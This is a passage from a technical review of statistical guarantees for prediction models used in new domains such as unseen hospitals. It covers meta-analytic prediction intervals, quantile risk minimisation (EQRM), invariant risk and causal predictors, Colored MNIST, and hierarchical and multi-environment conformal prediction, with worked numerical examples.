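| Breast cancer | Re-estimated in the new country | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer | Average of the other countries | 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Breast cancer | Taken from the nearest country | 0.96 | 0.15 to 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Vein thrombosis | Re-estimated in the new population | 0.98 | 0.60 to 1.35 | 0.03 |

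The average slope is close to 1 in every row, so reporting only averages would have made all four look well calibrated. With a re-estimated baseline, the breast cancer model's slope, considered alone, meets its criterion with a probability of about 0.98, and most of the remaining risk comes from the C statistic.

The two measures can't be treated separately. For the thrombosis model, the published intervals imply a probability of about 0.25 for an acceptable C statistic and 0.43 for an acceptable slope. If the two were independent, the probability that both are acceptable would be about 0.11. The joint estimate is 0.03, presumably because the slope tends to be above 1.1 in populations where the model ranks patients well. Kym Snell and colleagues account for this dependence with a two-dimensional Student's t distribution.

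The probability of meeting the criteria also depends heavily on which criteria are chosen. For the thrombosis model, lowering the required C statistic to 0.65 raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.43, and also widening the permitted slope range to 0.8–1.2 raises it to 0.73. The researchers recommend publishing the criteria in advance.

These probabilities are estimates, with no stated confidence that the true fraction of populations is at least as high. Even if the breast cancer model had met both criteria in all eight countries, counting could have shown only that it would meet them in at least 69% of countries, at 95% confidence. The model tested in each country was also slightly different, because it was fitted to the other seven, so 0.67 describes a way of building models more than any one model. The re-estimated baselines came from the same patients used for testing, which probably makes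 the result a little too favourable.

One country had an unusual pattern of deaths over time. Excluding it and using the average baseline raised the probability from 0.22 to 0.32. The higher figure applies only to countries that resemble the remaining seven, and someone planning to use the model in a ninth country may not know in advance whether that country does.

### How often prediction intervals are right

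Even when the normal assumption is true, the interval can be too narrow because τ̂ is a poor estimate. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each setting, always drawing the true effects from a normal distribution. With ten studies of equal size, the nominal 95% interval contained the new effect 94.6% of the time when the variance between studies was ten times the sampling variance within them, but only 88.3% of the time when the two variances were equal. Even with 100 studies, coverage was only 91.5% when the between-study variance was a tenth of the sampling variance.

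The variance between the ten hospitals is about eight times the sampling variance, which is close to the favourable case. If each hospital had tested the classifier on only 64 patients, the two variances would be about equal. Testing more patients per hospital therefore helps, but it does not tell us how risk is distributed beyond these ten hospitals.

Average coverage can also hide large differences between individual intervals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, recorded what fraction of the true distribution each simulated interval covered. With seven studies that varied substantially, the usual 95% intervals covered between 80% and 90% on average. But the median coverage of the intervals based on Student's t distribution was 98% or 99%, as most were wider than necessary and a minority were far too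 narrow.

A more elaborate method that simulates uncertainty in the spread raised the average to about 94%, but the lopsided pattern remained. With five studies, it covered more than 99% of the distribution in about 60% of simulations, and occasional coverages of 20% to 60% pulled the average down to 95%. Very narrow intervals often arise when τ̂ is zero, because the formula then treats all sites as identical. The 95% is a marginal figure, averaged over simulations, so a ministry with a single study cannot tell whether it has one of the narrow intervals.

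Mátrai and colleagues also drew true effects from skewed, two-peaked and flat distributions, and average coverage hardly fell. But none of these shapes has a heavy upper tail, and a 95% interval gives little information about the worst 1% of sites.

Suppose 3% of hospitals have an old scanner that raises the classifier's error rate to 0.6. A random sample of ten hospitals has about a 74% chance of including none of them. For the ten rates above, the normal model gives a 99% threshold of 0.24, but at least 3% of hospitals would exceed it, three times the 1% expected under the model. At least 3% would also exceed the 99.9% threshold, thirty times the expected share. If one of the ten hospitals did have an old scanner and the other nine had error rates of 0.12, the 95% threshold would be about 0.46. That is still too low for hospitals with old scanners, and it is needlessly high for the rest.

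The thresholds also depend on the scale assumed to be normal. Error rates and their log-odds, log(R/(1−R)), cannot both be normally distributed across hospitals, and ten hospitals are too few to tell which assumption is better. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (2017) addresses the choice of scale for the C statistic and measures of calibration. Fitting the normal model to the log-odds of the ten error rates, with equal weights, and converting back gives a 95% threshold of 0.21, almost the same as before, but raises the 99% threshold from 0.24 to 0.29.

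### A smoothed tail

The EQRM training algorithm estimates the risk distribution by averaging bell curves of bandwidth h, one centered on each observed risk, so it doesn't have to assume a single shape for the whole distribution. Without this smoothing, the estimate would give zero probability to any risk above the largest one observed. With it, half of the worst hospital's curve lies above that hospital's observed risk. Each of the ten hospitals' curves carries a tenth of the probability, so at least 5% of the total lies above the largest observed risk.

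At high levels, the other curves contribute almost nothing if their risks are well below the largest. The estimated quantile is then approximately

q̂ ≈ R_max + h Φ⁻¹(1 − m(1−α)),

where R_max is the largest observed risk and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For ten hospitals and α = 0.99, the multiplier of h is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The data enter this formula only through the largest risk and the bandwidth, and a rule of thumb sets the bandwidth.

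Eastwood and colleagues considered three such rules. For the ten hospitals, their default rule gives h = 0.029, Silverman's rule gives 0.021, and the median distance between pairs of risks gives 0.040. The table compares the resulting thresholds with those from the normal model.

| Assumption about the tail | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error rates | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
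| Normal log-odds | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Smoothed, Silverman's rule | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Smoothed, default rule | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Smoothed, median distance | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

At α = 0.95, all five thresholds are within 0.02 of each other. At α = 0.999, they range from 0.26 to 0.44, and there are no observations in that range to help choose between them. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that each bandwidth rule encodes an assumption about how heavy the upper tail is.

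The use of bell curves is another assumption. A normal curve falls off so quickly that the default rule puts the one-in-a-million threshold at an error rate of only 0.33, but ten hospitals are too few to show that fewer than one hospital in a million has a higher rate. With curves that end at a fixed distance, such as triangles, the estimate could never exceed R_max by more than that distance, even at α = 1. Neither shape would reveal the hospitals with old scanners if the sample missed them.

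The smoothed quantile is also only an estimate. Smoothing does not raise the level anyone can certify, but it changes which predictor the algorithm selects when α is close to 1.

### Why a level close to 1 favours equal risks

The effect is easiest to see if the algorithm fits a normal distribution to the training risks instead of smoothing them. It then minimises

μ̂_f + z σ̂_f, with z = Φ⁻¹(α),

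where μ̂_f and σ̂_f are the mean and standard deviation of the predictor's risks in the training domains. As α approaches 1, z grows without limit, and any difference between domains becomes very costly.

Suppose the class contains a predictor with the same risk r in every training domain. Its score is r, because its standard deviation is zero. The selected predictor must score at least as well, so its mean plus zσ̂_f is at most r. Its mean risk is therefore at most r, and if the loss is never negative, σ̂_f is at most r/z, which shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. In the limit, the algorithm finds what Eastwood and colleagues call a minimal invariant-risk predictor, the one with the lowest risk among all predictors whose risk is equal across domains.

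The bound tightens slowly as α approaches 1. With r = 0.3, this argument bounds the standard deviation by 0.13 at α = 0.99. Bounding it by 0.01 requires z = 30, where 1−α is less than 10^−197. At such values, α acts as the weight of a penalty on unequal risks and no longer describes a fraction of hospitals. The penalty is much like the one in V-REx (Krueger et al., 2021), which penalises the variance of the training risks directly.

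With smoothing, the same argument shows that the bandwidth must shrink to zero. The risks become equal only if a zero bandwidth implies a zero standard deviation. The default rule ensures this because it makes the bandwidth a multiple of the standard deviation. Silverman's rule does not, because it uses the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the risks) whenever that gives a smaller bandwidth. If a predictor has a risk of 0.12 at eight hospitals and 0.30 at two, its interquartile range is zero. Its estimated quantile then stays at 0.30 however close α is to 1, and the algorithm chooses it over a predictor with a risk of 0.35 everywhere.

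Equal risk across the training domains does not by itself imply anything about risk in new ones. A classifier that memorises its training records has zero risk at every hospital that supplied them. For equal risk to carry over to unseen hospitals, those hospitals must have something in common with the training hospitals, and Eastwood and colleagues assume a shared causal mechanism.

### When equal risk identifies the causes

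In a causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus random noise. Domains differ because interventions change these functions. For example, a new scanner might change how an image depends on a disease without changing what causes the disease. The causal predictor uses only the label's direct causes and combines them as the label's true mechanism does. If that mechanism is the same in every domain, changes to the other variables cannot affect the predictor's errors.

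Theorem 4.4 in the paper gives conditions under which the causal predictor is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor:

1. The label is a linear function of observed variables plus noise, Y = β·X + N. Variables that are not direct causes have a coefficient of zero in β.
2. The learner chooses among all linear predictors, so the causal one is available.
3. The loss is the squared error.
4. The causal predictor has the same risk in every domain. Its error is N, so the noise must have the same average square everywhere.
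5. The domains differ enough that no other linear predictor has an equal risk in all of them that is as low as the causal predictor's.

To express the last condition mathematically, let d be the difference between the true coefficients and those of another predictor. That predictor's risk in domain i exceeds the causal predictor's by

dᵀ Cov_i(X, X) d + 2 dᵀ Cov_i(X, N).

A minimal invariant-risk predictor must have the same excess in every domain, and that excess cannot be positive because the causal predictor achieves zero. The condition requires d = 0 to be the only solution. The theorem follows immediately, so the result is informative mainly for its examples of when the condition holds.

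For a variable that is an effect of the label, one extra domain is enough if an intervention there sets the variable to a new value, shifts it, or changes its noise. If the intervention only multiplies the variable by a constant, it takes two extra domains with different constants. Variables that are not effects of the label need no intervention if they vary enough for a regression to separate their influences. Earlier results by Peters and colleagues and by Krueger and colleagues required interventions on every variable.

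A few well-chosen domains can therefore replace a large random sample, and the result covers every domain that shares the mechanism, however rare. But the proof assumes unlimited data in each domain. With finite samples, the result holds only approximately, and the theorem gives no confidence level 1−δ.

### One cause and one effect

In the linear problem from the discussion of quantile training, y equals a cause x₁ plus noise of variance 2, and x₂ equals y plus noise of variance s, which differs between domains. For a predictor b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the risk is

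R = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)² v₁ + 2(1 − b₂)² + b₂² s,

where v₁ is the variance of x₁. Two domains, with s = 1 and s = 2, are enough to find the cause. The risks in these domains differ by b₂², so they are equal only if b₂ = 0. The remaining risk is lowest at b₁ = 1, which is the causal predictor, with a risk of 2 in every domain.

The predictor trained for the median domain has a risk of 0.67 where s = 1, and the causal predictor does better only in domains where s exceeds 4. The causal predictor protects against domains where x₂ is very noisy, but it triples the risk in the typical domain. In the simulation of 1,000 domains, the learned coefficients approached 1 and 0 as α approached 1, and the risk distribution narrowed towards a single value.

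The result depends on which variance changes. If only v₁ differs between domains, the risks are equal whenever b₁ + b₂ = 1. Nothing has intervened on the effect, so many predictors have equal risk and the causal one is not the best of them. With s = 1, the best has b₂ = 2/3, the same as the predictor trained for the median domain. (The paper's appendix states that the solution uses only the cause or only the effect, depending on which noise is larger, but minimising the formula gives this mixture.)

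### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is an artificial test of whether a classifier can learn to ignore a misleading clue. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the task is to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The experimenters deliberately mislabel some images, so that the digit's shape indicates the recorded label 75% of the time in every domain. Red indicates the first class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

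A classifier that uses only colour therefore has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in the training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. One that uses only shape has an error rate of 0.25 in all three. The colour classifier has both the lower average error and the lower maximum error over the training domains. With the normal-distribution score, colour gets 0.15 + 0.071z and shape gets 0.25, so shape has the lower score once z exceeds 1.41, which corresponds to α above about 0.92.

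Eastwood and colleagues trained neural networks on this problem and report the mean accuracy in the test domain over ten runs.

| Training method | Random start | After ordinary pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Minimising the worst training group's loss | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| EQRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

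An oracle trained on grey digits with standard training reached 72.1% accuracy. After pretraining, EQRM came within a percentage point of it, so the network had learned to rely almost entirely on shape. V-REx did equally well, as expected, because the two methods are similar near α = 1. Without pretraining, none of the methods came close to the oracle, which suggests that reaching the right predictor depends on how training proceeds as well as on the objective.

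The experimenters used values of α between 1 − e^−100 and 1 − e^−1000, which correspond to z between about 14 and 45. They selected α, and the settings of the rival methods, by accuracy on test-domain data, which they call "not ideal" and hard to avoid on Colored MNIST. A hospital cannot choose α this way before it has labelled data of its own. The result shows that EQRM can find the stable predictor if someone already knows that colour will be misleading, but not that a user could tell from the two training domains how large α should be.

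The test domain is also not a plausible random draw from a population that produced the two training domains, so no guarantee about proportions would cover it. Accuracy is high because the experimenters built a constant relation between shape and label into the data.

### Noise that differs between domains

The experimenters also made the shape equally reliable in every domain, as the theorem's condition on noise requires. Real data may be less uniform. One hospital might confirm every diagnosis with a biopsy while another relies on a single doctor's opinion, or one might treat more patients with ambiguous symptoms. The causal predictor's risk then differs between hospitals, so a search for equal risks moves away from it.

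In the linear problem, suppose the noise in y has a variance of 1 in half of the domains and 4 in the rest, while the noise in x₂ has a variance of 3 in all of them. The causal predictor's risk is then 1 or 4, depending on the domain. Each predictor with b₂ = 1 has the same risk in every domain, and the best of them uses only the effect, x₂, with a risk of 3. The algorithm selects this predictor as α approaches 1, even though it ignores the cause. In a new domain where the noise in x₂ has a variance of 10, its risk would be 10. The causal predictor's risk would still be at most 4 if the variance of the noise in y stayed within its earlier range.

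If the noise in both y and x₂ varies, no predictor has equal risk in every domain, so investigators can at least tell that something is wrong. If only the noise in y varies, an equal-risk predictor exists but uses the wrong variable, and investigators can't detect this from its equal risks.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a predictor that is optimal in every domain, whatever its risk there, so it does not need equal noise. Eastwood and colleagues argue that it is better for discovering causes, and that equal risk is better for stable performance. If the noise in y can grow without limit, so can the causal predictor's risk, while the predictor that uses x₂ alone keeps a risk of 3. But this stability also requires an assumption about unobserved domains, namely that the noise in x₂ stays the same there.

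Investigators can rarely check whether the noise is equal. A direct check would compare the causal predictor's risk across domains, but the method is meant to find that predictor in the first place. Even a successful check would cover only the observed domains. If a proposed causal predictor had the same risk at 30 new hospitals, counting would certify that risk for 90.5% of hospitals at 95% confidence. Extending the claim to the other 9.5% would still require assuming that they share the mechanism and the noise.

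## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage in a new domain

The predictors considered so far give one answer per patient, and the guarantees limit how often that answer is wrong. Investigators can also fix the permitted error rate t in advance and make the predictor's answers less precise until their error rate is no higher than t. The predictor might return a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, or predict a hospital stay of three to nine days instead of six. The loss is 1 if the truth lies outside the set or interval and 0 otherwise, so the risk in a domain is the rate at which the predictions miss the truth, and coverage is 1 minus this risk.

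A predictor that always returns every possible answer has perfect coverage, so the difficulty is reaching the required coverage with sets small enough to be useful.

### Conformal prediction in a single domain

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any predictor into one that returns sets with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained predictor f and n labelled examples not used to train it. It has three steps.

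1. Give each of the n calibration examples a score that measures how badly f did on it. For a numerical label the score is usually the error |y − f(x)|. For a diagnosis it could be 1 minus the probability that f gave to the correct one.
2. Let τ be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1−t)(n+1) rounded up.
3. For a new input x, return every y whose score would be at most τ. For numerical labels this is the interval f(x) ± τ.

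Suppose one hospital calibrates a model that predicts length of stay on 99 patients, with t = 0.1. Then k = 90, and if the 90th smallest error is 3.1 days, every patient gets an interval of ±3.1 days around the prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it is at most τ with probability at least 90/100. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model produces wide intervals. With fewer than nine calibration patients, k would exceed n and the interval would be infinite.

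This argument requires exchangeable examples. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) point out in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that grouped data, such as patients from several hospitals, usually do not meet this condition.

### Covering one example from a new domain

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends conformal prediction to this setting. One of its methods picks one example at random from each of the m calibration domains. Those m examples and one from the new domain are exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction works. But picking one example per domain discards most of the data, and a different random pick can give a noticeably different interval.

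Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps all the examples. Each calibration domain gets a total weight of 1/(m+1), which its examples share equally. The remaining 1/(m+1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new domain. The threshold τ is the smallest value at which the scores up to τ have a total weight of at least 1−t. If the domains are exchangeable, and so are the examples within each domain, then

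Pr[Y lies in the set for X] ≥ 1 − t,

where the probability covers the calibration domains, the new domain and one example (X, Y) from it. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most 1 − t + 2/(m+1).

Leaving out the infinite score gives another method by Dunn and colleagues, who had proved it valid only as the number of domains goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues showed that its coverage falls short of the target by at most (1−t)/(m+1). They compared the methods in a simulation with a target of 80%.

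| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Average width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Same weights, no infinite score | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| One random example per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With ten groups, the infinite score makes the difference between too little coverage and somewhat too much. With 50 it hardly matters.

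All these guarantees concern a single patient and, like bounds on average risk, allow the errors to be concentrated in a few hospitals.

### Covering most examples in most new domains

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, aim for prediction sets that contain the true label for at least a fraction 1−t of the examples in a new domain, with probability at least α. Their split method trains a predictor on some of the domains and calibrates on m others. It takes a quantile of the nonconformity scores within each calibration domain, then a quantile of those m values.

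1. In each calibration domain i, compute the scores of its n examples and let S_i be the k-th smallest, where k is (1−t)(n+1) rounded up.
2. Across domains, let τ be the j-th smallest of S_1, …, S_m, where j is α(m+1) rounded up.
3. In the new domain, return every y whose score is at most τ.

For example, suppose nine hospitals calibrate the length-of-stay model on 19 patients each, with t = 0.1 and α = 0.8. At each hospital, S_i is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. The nine values, in days, are 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.6 and 9.0. Here j = 8, so every patient at a new hospital gets an interval of ±4.6 days, the eighth smallest value. At α = 0.9, the method would use the largest value and give ±9.0 days. At α = 0.95, j would be 10, which exceeds the number of hospitals, so the interval would be infinite.

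To see why the method works, suppose the tenth hospital has also recorded how long 19 of its patients stayed, and let S_10 be the 18th smallest of their errors. The model was trained on data from other hospitals, so the ten values are exchangeable, and S_10 is equally likely to have any rank among them. S_10 is therefore no larger than τ, the eighth smallest of the other nine, with probability at least 8/10. In that case, at least 18 of the 19 patients have errors of at most τ, so their true lengths of stay lie inside their intervals.

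The proof treats each hospital's records as a single object, so patients at one hospital need not be independent. For example, the guarantee would still hold if an infection lengthened every stay on a ward. However, it applies to a sample of patients collected in the same way as the calibration samples. Any claim about the hospital's true coverage rate must also allow for sampling error, as with measured error rates.

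The 80% is also marginal. By the order-statistic argument, we can be 95% confident that the eighth of nine values is high enough for at least 57% of hospitals.

By Markov's inequality, a strict enough guarantee for a single patient also implies one for most hospitals, but this approach needs more calibration hospitals than the two-quantile method. To cover 90% of a new hospital's patients with probability 0.8, HCP would have to run at 98% coverage, where it needs 49 calibration hospitals to give finite intervals, while the two-quantile method needs four.

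Dunn and colleagues had already built an interval, which they called double conformal, from two successive quantiles. They used it only to guarantee coverage of a single example, and it was much wider than that purpose required.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

When there are only five domains, the split method might train on two and calibrate on three. Duchi and colleagues' multi-environment jackknife-minmax instead uses every domain for both training and calibration. For each of the m domains, it trains a predictor on all the others and uses that predictor to compute S_i in the held-out domain i. It finds τ from these m values as before. The interval for a new input runs from the lowest of the m predictions minus τ to the highest plus τ.

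This method has the same guarantee as the split method, but it requires m rounds of training, and its intervals widen as the predictors disagree more. It is usually worthwhile with few domains, because a predictor trained on four domains can be much better than one trained on two, and five calibration values allow a higher level α than three. With many domains, half are enough to train a good predictor, and taking the extremes of many predictions mainly widens the intervals.

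Duchi and colleagues also tried a less cautious version that takes quantiles of the m lower and upper limits instead of the extreme predictions. Its intervals were shorter, but on real data they reached the required coverage only when α was high.

### Electrodes and camera traps

Duchi and colleagues' first dataset comes from electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Researchers exposed 15 electrodes to known concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages, about 20,000 times per electrode. The electrodes differ in how they were built and used, so each one is a domain. In each of 100 repetitions, Duchi and colleagues used five random electrodes for training and calibration and tested on the other ten.

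At t = 0.05, both methods covered the required share of electrodes, and the jackknife intervals were shorter. But when α was above 0.67, multi-environment conformal prediction returned the entire range from 0 to 2,000, whatever the value of t. This follows from the number of domains, because the split method gives a finite τ only if α is at most m/(m+1), which is 0.67 for two calibration electrodes and 0.75 for three.

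The second dataset has pictures from 219 camera traps, with 57 possible labels. Duchi and colleagues trained and calibrated on 50 cameras and tested on 169, repeating this 20 times. Both methods again reached the required coverage, but now the split method returned smaller sets.

They also compared their methods with HCP and a leave-one-out version of it. When they adjusted α so that their sets covered a slightly higher fraction of all test examples than HCP's, the sets were similar in size. On these data, guaranteeing coverage of most examples in most domains therefore made the sets little wider at equal overall coverage. Most of the width comes from requiring a high α with few domains.

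### Resizing the sets with a few labels from the new domain

In the nine-hospital example, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 doubled the interval's width everywhere because the model does badly at one hospital. Duchi and colleagues reduce this effect with a small labelled sample from the new domain.

They draw a sample of the same size from each calibration domain and use a high quantile of the sample's scores as that domain's size factor. (They choose the 0.95-quantile, which is the largest score for samples of 20 or 30.) They divide the domain's remaining scores by this factor, take the two quantiles as before, and multiply the result by the new domain's size factor. Every domain goes through the same steps, so the adjusted values are still exchangeable and the proof still applies.

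Suppose the eighth smallest of the nine hospitals' values is 1.1 after the division. A new hospital with a size factor of 2.5 days then gets intervals of about ±2.8 days, and one with a factor of 8 days gets ±8.8 days. Without resizing, both would get ±4.6 days, which is too wide for the first and probably too narrow for the second.

With 30 labelled readings per electrode or 20 labelled pictures per camera, resizing made the sets smaller on average and kept the coverage. It helped less when t was close to zero, because the coverage then depends on the largest errors in each domain, which are hard to estimate from a small sample.

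### Separate levels for examples, new tasks and calibration tasks

The guarantees of Duchi and colleagues average over the choice of calibration domains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, separate this source of error from the others. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) In their meta-learning setting, each new task comes with a few labelled examples, the adaptation set A. If f_A is the adapted model and R is the rate at which its sets miss the truth, the guarantee is

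Pr_S{ Pr_{D,A}[R(f_A, D) ≤ t] ≥ α } ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the guarantee defined at the start, except that the adaptation set is also random. The threshold t applies to examples within a task, α to new tasks and their adaptation sets, and 1−δ to the calibration tasks.

The algorithm again has two steps. First, it adapts the model to each calibration task and uses the exact binomial bound to find a cut-off τ_i at which the true miss rate is at most t, with confidence 1 − (1−α)/2. Then it treats τ_1, …, τ_m as a sample and computes an upper tolerance limit that holds for a fraction 1 − (1−α)/2 of tasks, with confidence 1−δ.

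This limit can fail in a new task for two reasons. The cut-off that the first step would have produced there may be above the limit, or an unlucky sample may have made that cut-off too low. Each has a probability of at most (1−α)/2, so the limit fails with probability at most 1−α. The method doesn't have to compute the new task's own cut-off, so it needs labels there only for adaptation.

Park and colleagues used t = 0.1, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.00001 in most experiments. The second step then has to cover 95% of tasks, which takes at least 225 calibration tasks.

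In one experiment, each task was to sort photographs into five classes after seeing five labelled images of each. With 500 calibration tasks of 2,500 images each, the prediction sets missed the correct class for at most 10% of images in at least 90% of trials, as required. Pooling all the calibration examples did not meet this requirement, nor did an earlier method by Fisch and colleagues. Calibrating on 100 extra labelled images from each new task met it but gave larger sets. The results were similar for classifying relations between entities in sentences and for predicting heart attacks from health surveys.

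These experiments do not closely match the assumption that tasks are independent draws from one population. For the photographs, the calibration tasks all came from combinations of the same 16 classes, while the test tasks came from 20 other classes. For the surveys, the calibration tasks dated from 2015 to 2019 and the test tasks from 2020. The prediction sets worked even though the theorem does not cover these conditions. However, 500 tasks drawn from the same 16 classes contain much less information about new classes than 500 independent tasks would.

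### Why no method can promise coverage in every domain

A patient at the tenth hospital would prefer a guarantee for that hospital to one for most hospitals. Duchi and colleagues show that a guarantee for a particular hospital is essentially impossible without further assumptions, even if the method takes the hospital's identity as an input.

The proof alters the real population by choosing a group of domains so rare that m draws will probably miss it, and replacing the labels there with numbers spread evenly over an enormous range. The observed domains almost always look the same as before, so the method returns the same intervals. Finite intervals would miss almost all the labels in the altered domains if the range were wide enough. A method that guarantees coverage in every domain, whatever the population, must therefore return infinite intervals in those domains most of the time, even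 in the original population. The theorem applies to intervals whose width may depend on the domain but not on the individual input.

The argument requires each domain to have a low probability of being drawn. If a country had only five hospitals and each was equally likely to be drawn, a large sample would include them all, and the method could calibrate on each separately.

Guarantees for known types of domain are still possible. Duchi and colleagues adapt a method by Gibbs and colleagues so that coverage holds on average within chosen groups, such as rural and urban hospitals. Each group needs enough calibration domains, which at α = 0.9 means at least nine hospitals each for two non-overlapping groups. The guarantee would still allow failures at a tenth of the rural hospitals.

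A different compromise is to penalise large failures more heavily. When there are several measurements for each input, Lee and colleagues control the second moment of the miss rate, which gives inputs with very poor coverage more weight than an average would. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) develops a related guarantee for data without repeated measurements by artificially grouping similar examples. Both papers concern coverage at particular inputs rather than in particular domains.

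Coverage in every domain is also possible if all the domains are known in advance. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) constructs sets that reach the required coverage in each of several known domains, such as for a new patient at any of the hospitals that supplied data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) considers data that mix known domains in unknown proportions. In a test with 100 mixtures of 26 image domains, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the required coverage on some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst domain reached it on all of them but gave far more coverage than required. Three adaptive methods also reached it on all of them, and their coverage varied less than that of ordinary conformal prediction. Neither paper addresses a hospital unlike any in the data.

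### The price of having few domains

The table shows the minimum number of calibration domains each method needs before it can return a prediction set smaller than the full range of answers. These counts exclude the domains used for training.

| Guarantee | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example from a new domain, with this probability (HCP) | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Most examples in a new domain, with this probability (two quantiles) | 9 | 19 | 99 |
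| Most examples in this share of domains, with 95% confidence (largest S_i) | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| True miss rate at most t in this share of tasks, with 95% confidence (Park and colleagues) | 59 | 119 | 598 |

With these minimum numbers of calibration domains, the second, third and fourth methods take their cut-off from the worst domain, so the prediction sets are often too large to be useful. A classifier that returns 20 of 57 species, or an interval of ±9 days for a stay of about a week, meets its guarantee but hardly narrows down the answer. Adding more examples from the same domains does not reduce the number of domains required.

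A few labelled examples from the new domain can help more. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends HCP to use them. A new group with only a handful of examples is not exchangeable with complete groups, so the method picks one of the other groups at random, removes it from the calibration data and assigns its size to the new group. If that size is 21 and 20 labelled examples are already available, only one score is unknown, so the infinite score needs much less weight. The method also uses half of the labelled examples to shift its predictions towards the new group's average, and it makes the same kind of adjustment in every calibration group.

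In a simulation with ten calibration groups, HCP could not give finite intervals at 95% coverage, but the new method could when it had at least 14 examples from the new group. At 90% coverage, where both methods work, using 20 examples from the new group reduced the average width from 33.5 to 13.6. Without adjusting the predictions to the new group, the width fell only to 26.7, so most of the reduction came from better predictions.

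Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in areas of California, using 20 other areas as reference groups and a target of 90%.

| Method | Local examples | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | None used | 98.3% | $531,277 |
| Extended method | 5 | 97.0% | $315,773 |
| Extended method | 20 | 93.8% | $174,906 |

Even the shortest of these intervals gives little information about one person's income. Unlike HCP, the extended method also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to the distribution of its data. This assumption would fail if large hospitals treated sicker patients. Moderate violations had little effect in the paper's simulations, but the guarantee does not apply when the assumption is violated.

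Ordinary conformal prediction on the 20 local examples alone gave an average width of $211,223, and with fewer examples its intervals were infinite. With 20 local examples, using data from other areas therefore shortened the intervals by about a sixth, but the purely local method needs no assumption about how the new area relates to the others.

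## When the new domain is not a random draw from the same population

Almost all the guarantees so far assume that there is a population of domains with some distribution Q, that the observed domains are independent draws from Q, and that the new domain is another draw from Q. (Marginal guarantees need only exchangeability.) The certificate that 90.5% of hospitals have an error rate of at most 0.24 assumes nothing else about hospitals, so it is only as credible as these assumptions.

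### Which population, and what counts as a domain

The 31st hospital belongs to many populations. It might be a US hospital, a rural hospital and a hospital with an old scanner, and the classifier may fail at a different fraction of the hospitals in each population. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The probability of an event depends on how people classify it, and the event itself does not determine which class to use.

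Suppose 10 of the 30 tested hospitals are rural, including both hospitals with error rates above 0.2. The exact binomial bound then gives these results, each with 95% confidence.

| Class | Hospitals tested | Error rate above 0.2 | Certified share at or below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 30 | 2 | 80.5% |
| Urban | 20 | 0 | 86.1% |
| Rural | 10 | 2 | 49.3% |

A rural hospital would rather have the figure for rural hospitals, but that figure comes from a third of the data. A class that contained only hospitals exactly like the 31st would probably include none of the tested hospitals.

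If a probability is always relative to a class, a statement about all hospitals and a statement about rural ones do not conflict, but a rural hospital still has to decide which figure to act on. Treating Q as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help, because we must still decide which hospitals to regard as alike.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes milder when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once. Statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, though they cannot solve it for a single individual. This helps a health ministry more than it helps the 31st hospital, but even the ministry needs many hospitals of every type. To certify 90% of hospitals within each of ten separate types, with 95% confidence in all ten statements together, it would need at least 51 of each type, or 510 in total.

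The existence of a population is also easier to defend for some domains than for others. Hospitals are listed in a register, so Q can be defined as random selection from that list, but camera sites have no register, so Q describes little more than where people tend to set up cameras. De Finetti's theorem partly addresses this problem, because it implies that anyone who regards an unlimited sequence of domains as exchangeable must, to be consistent, treat them as independent draws from some unknown Q. The investigator then needs only to judge that the order of the domains carries no information, which is hard to defend when the most enthusiastic hospitals join first.

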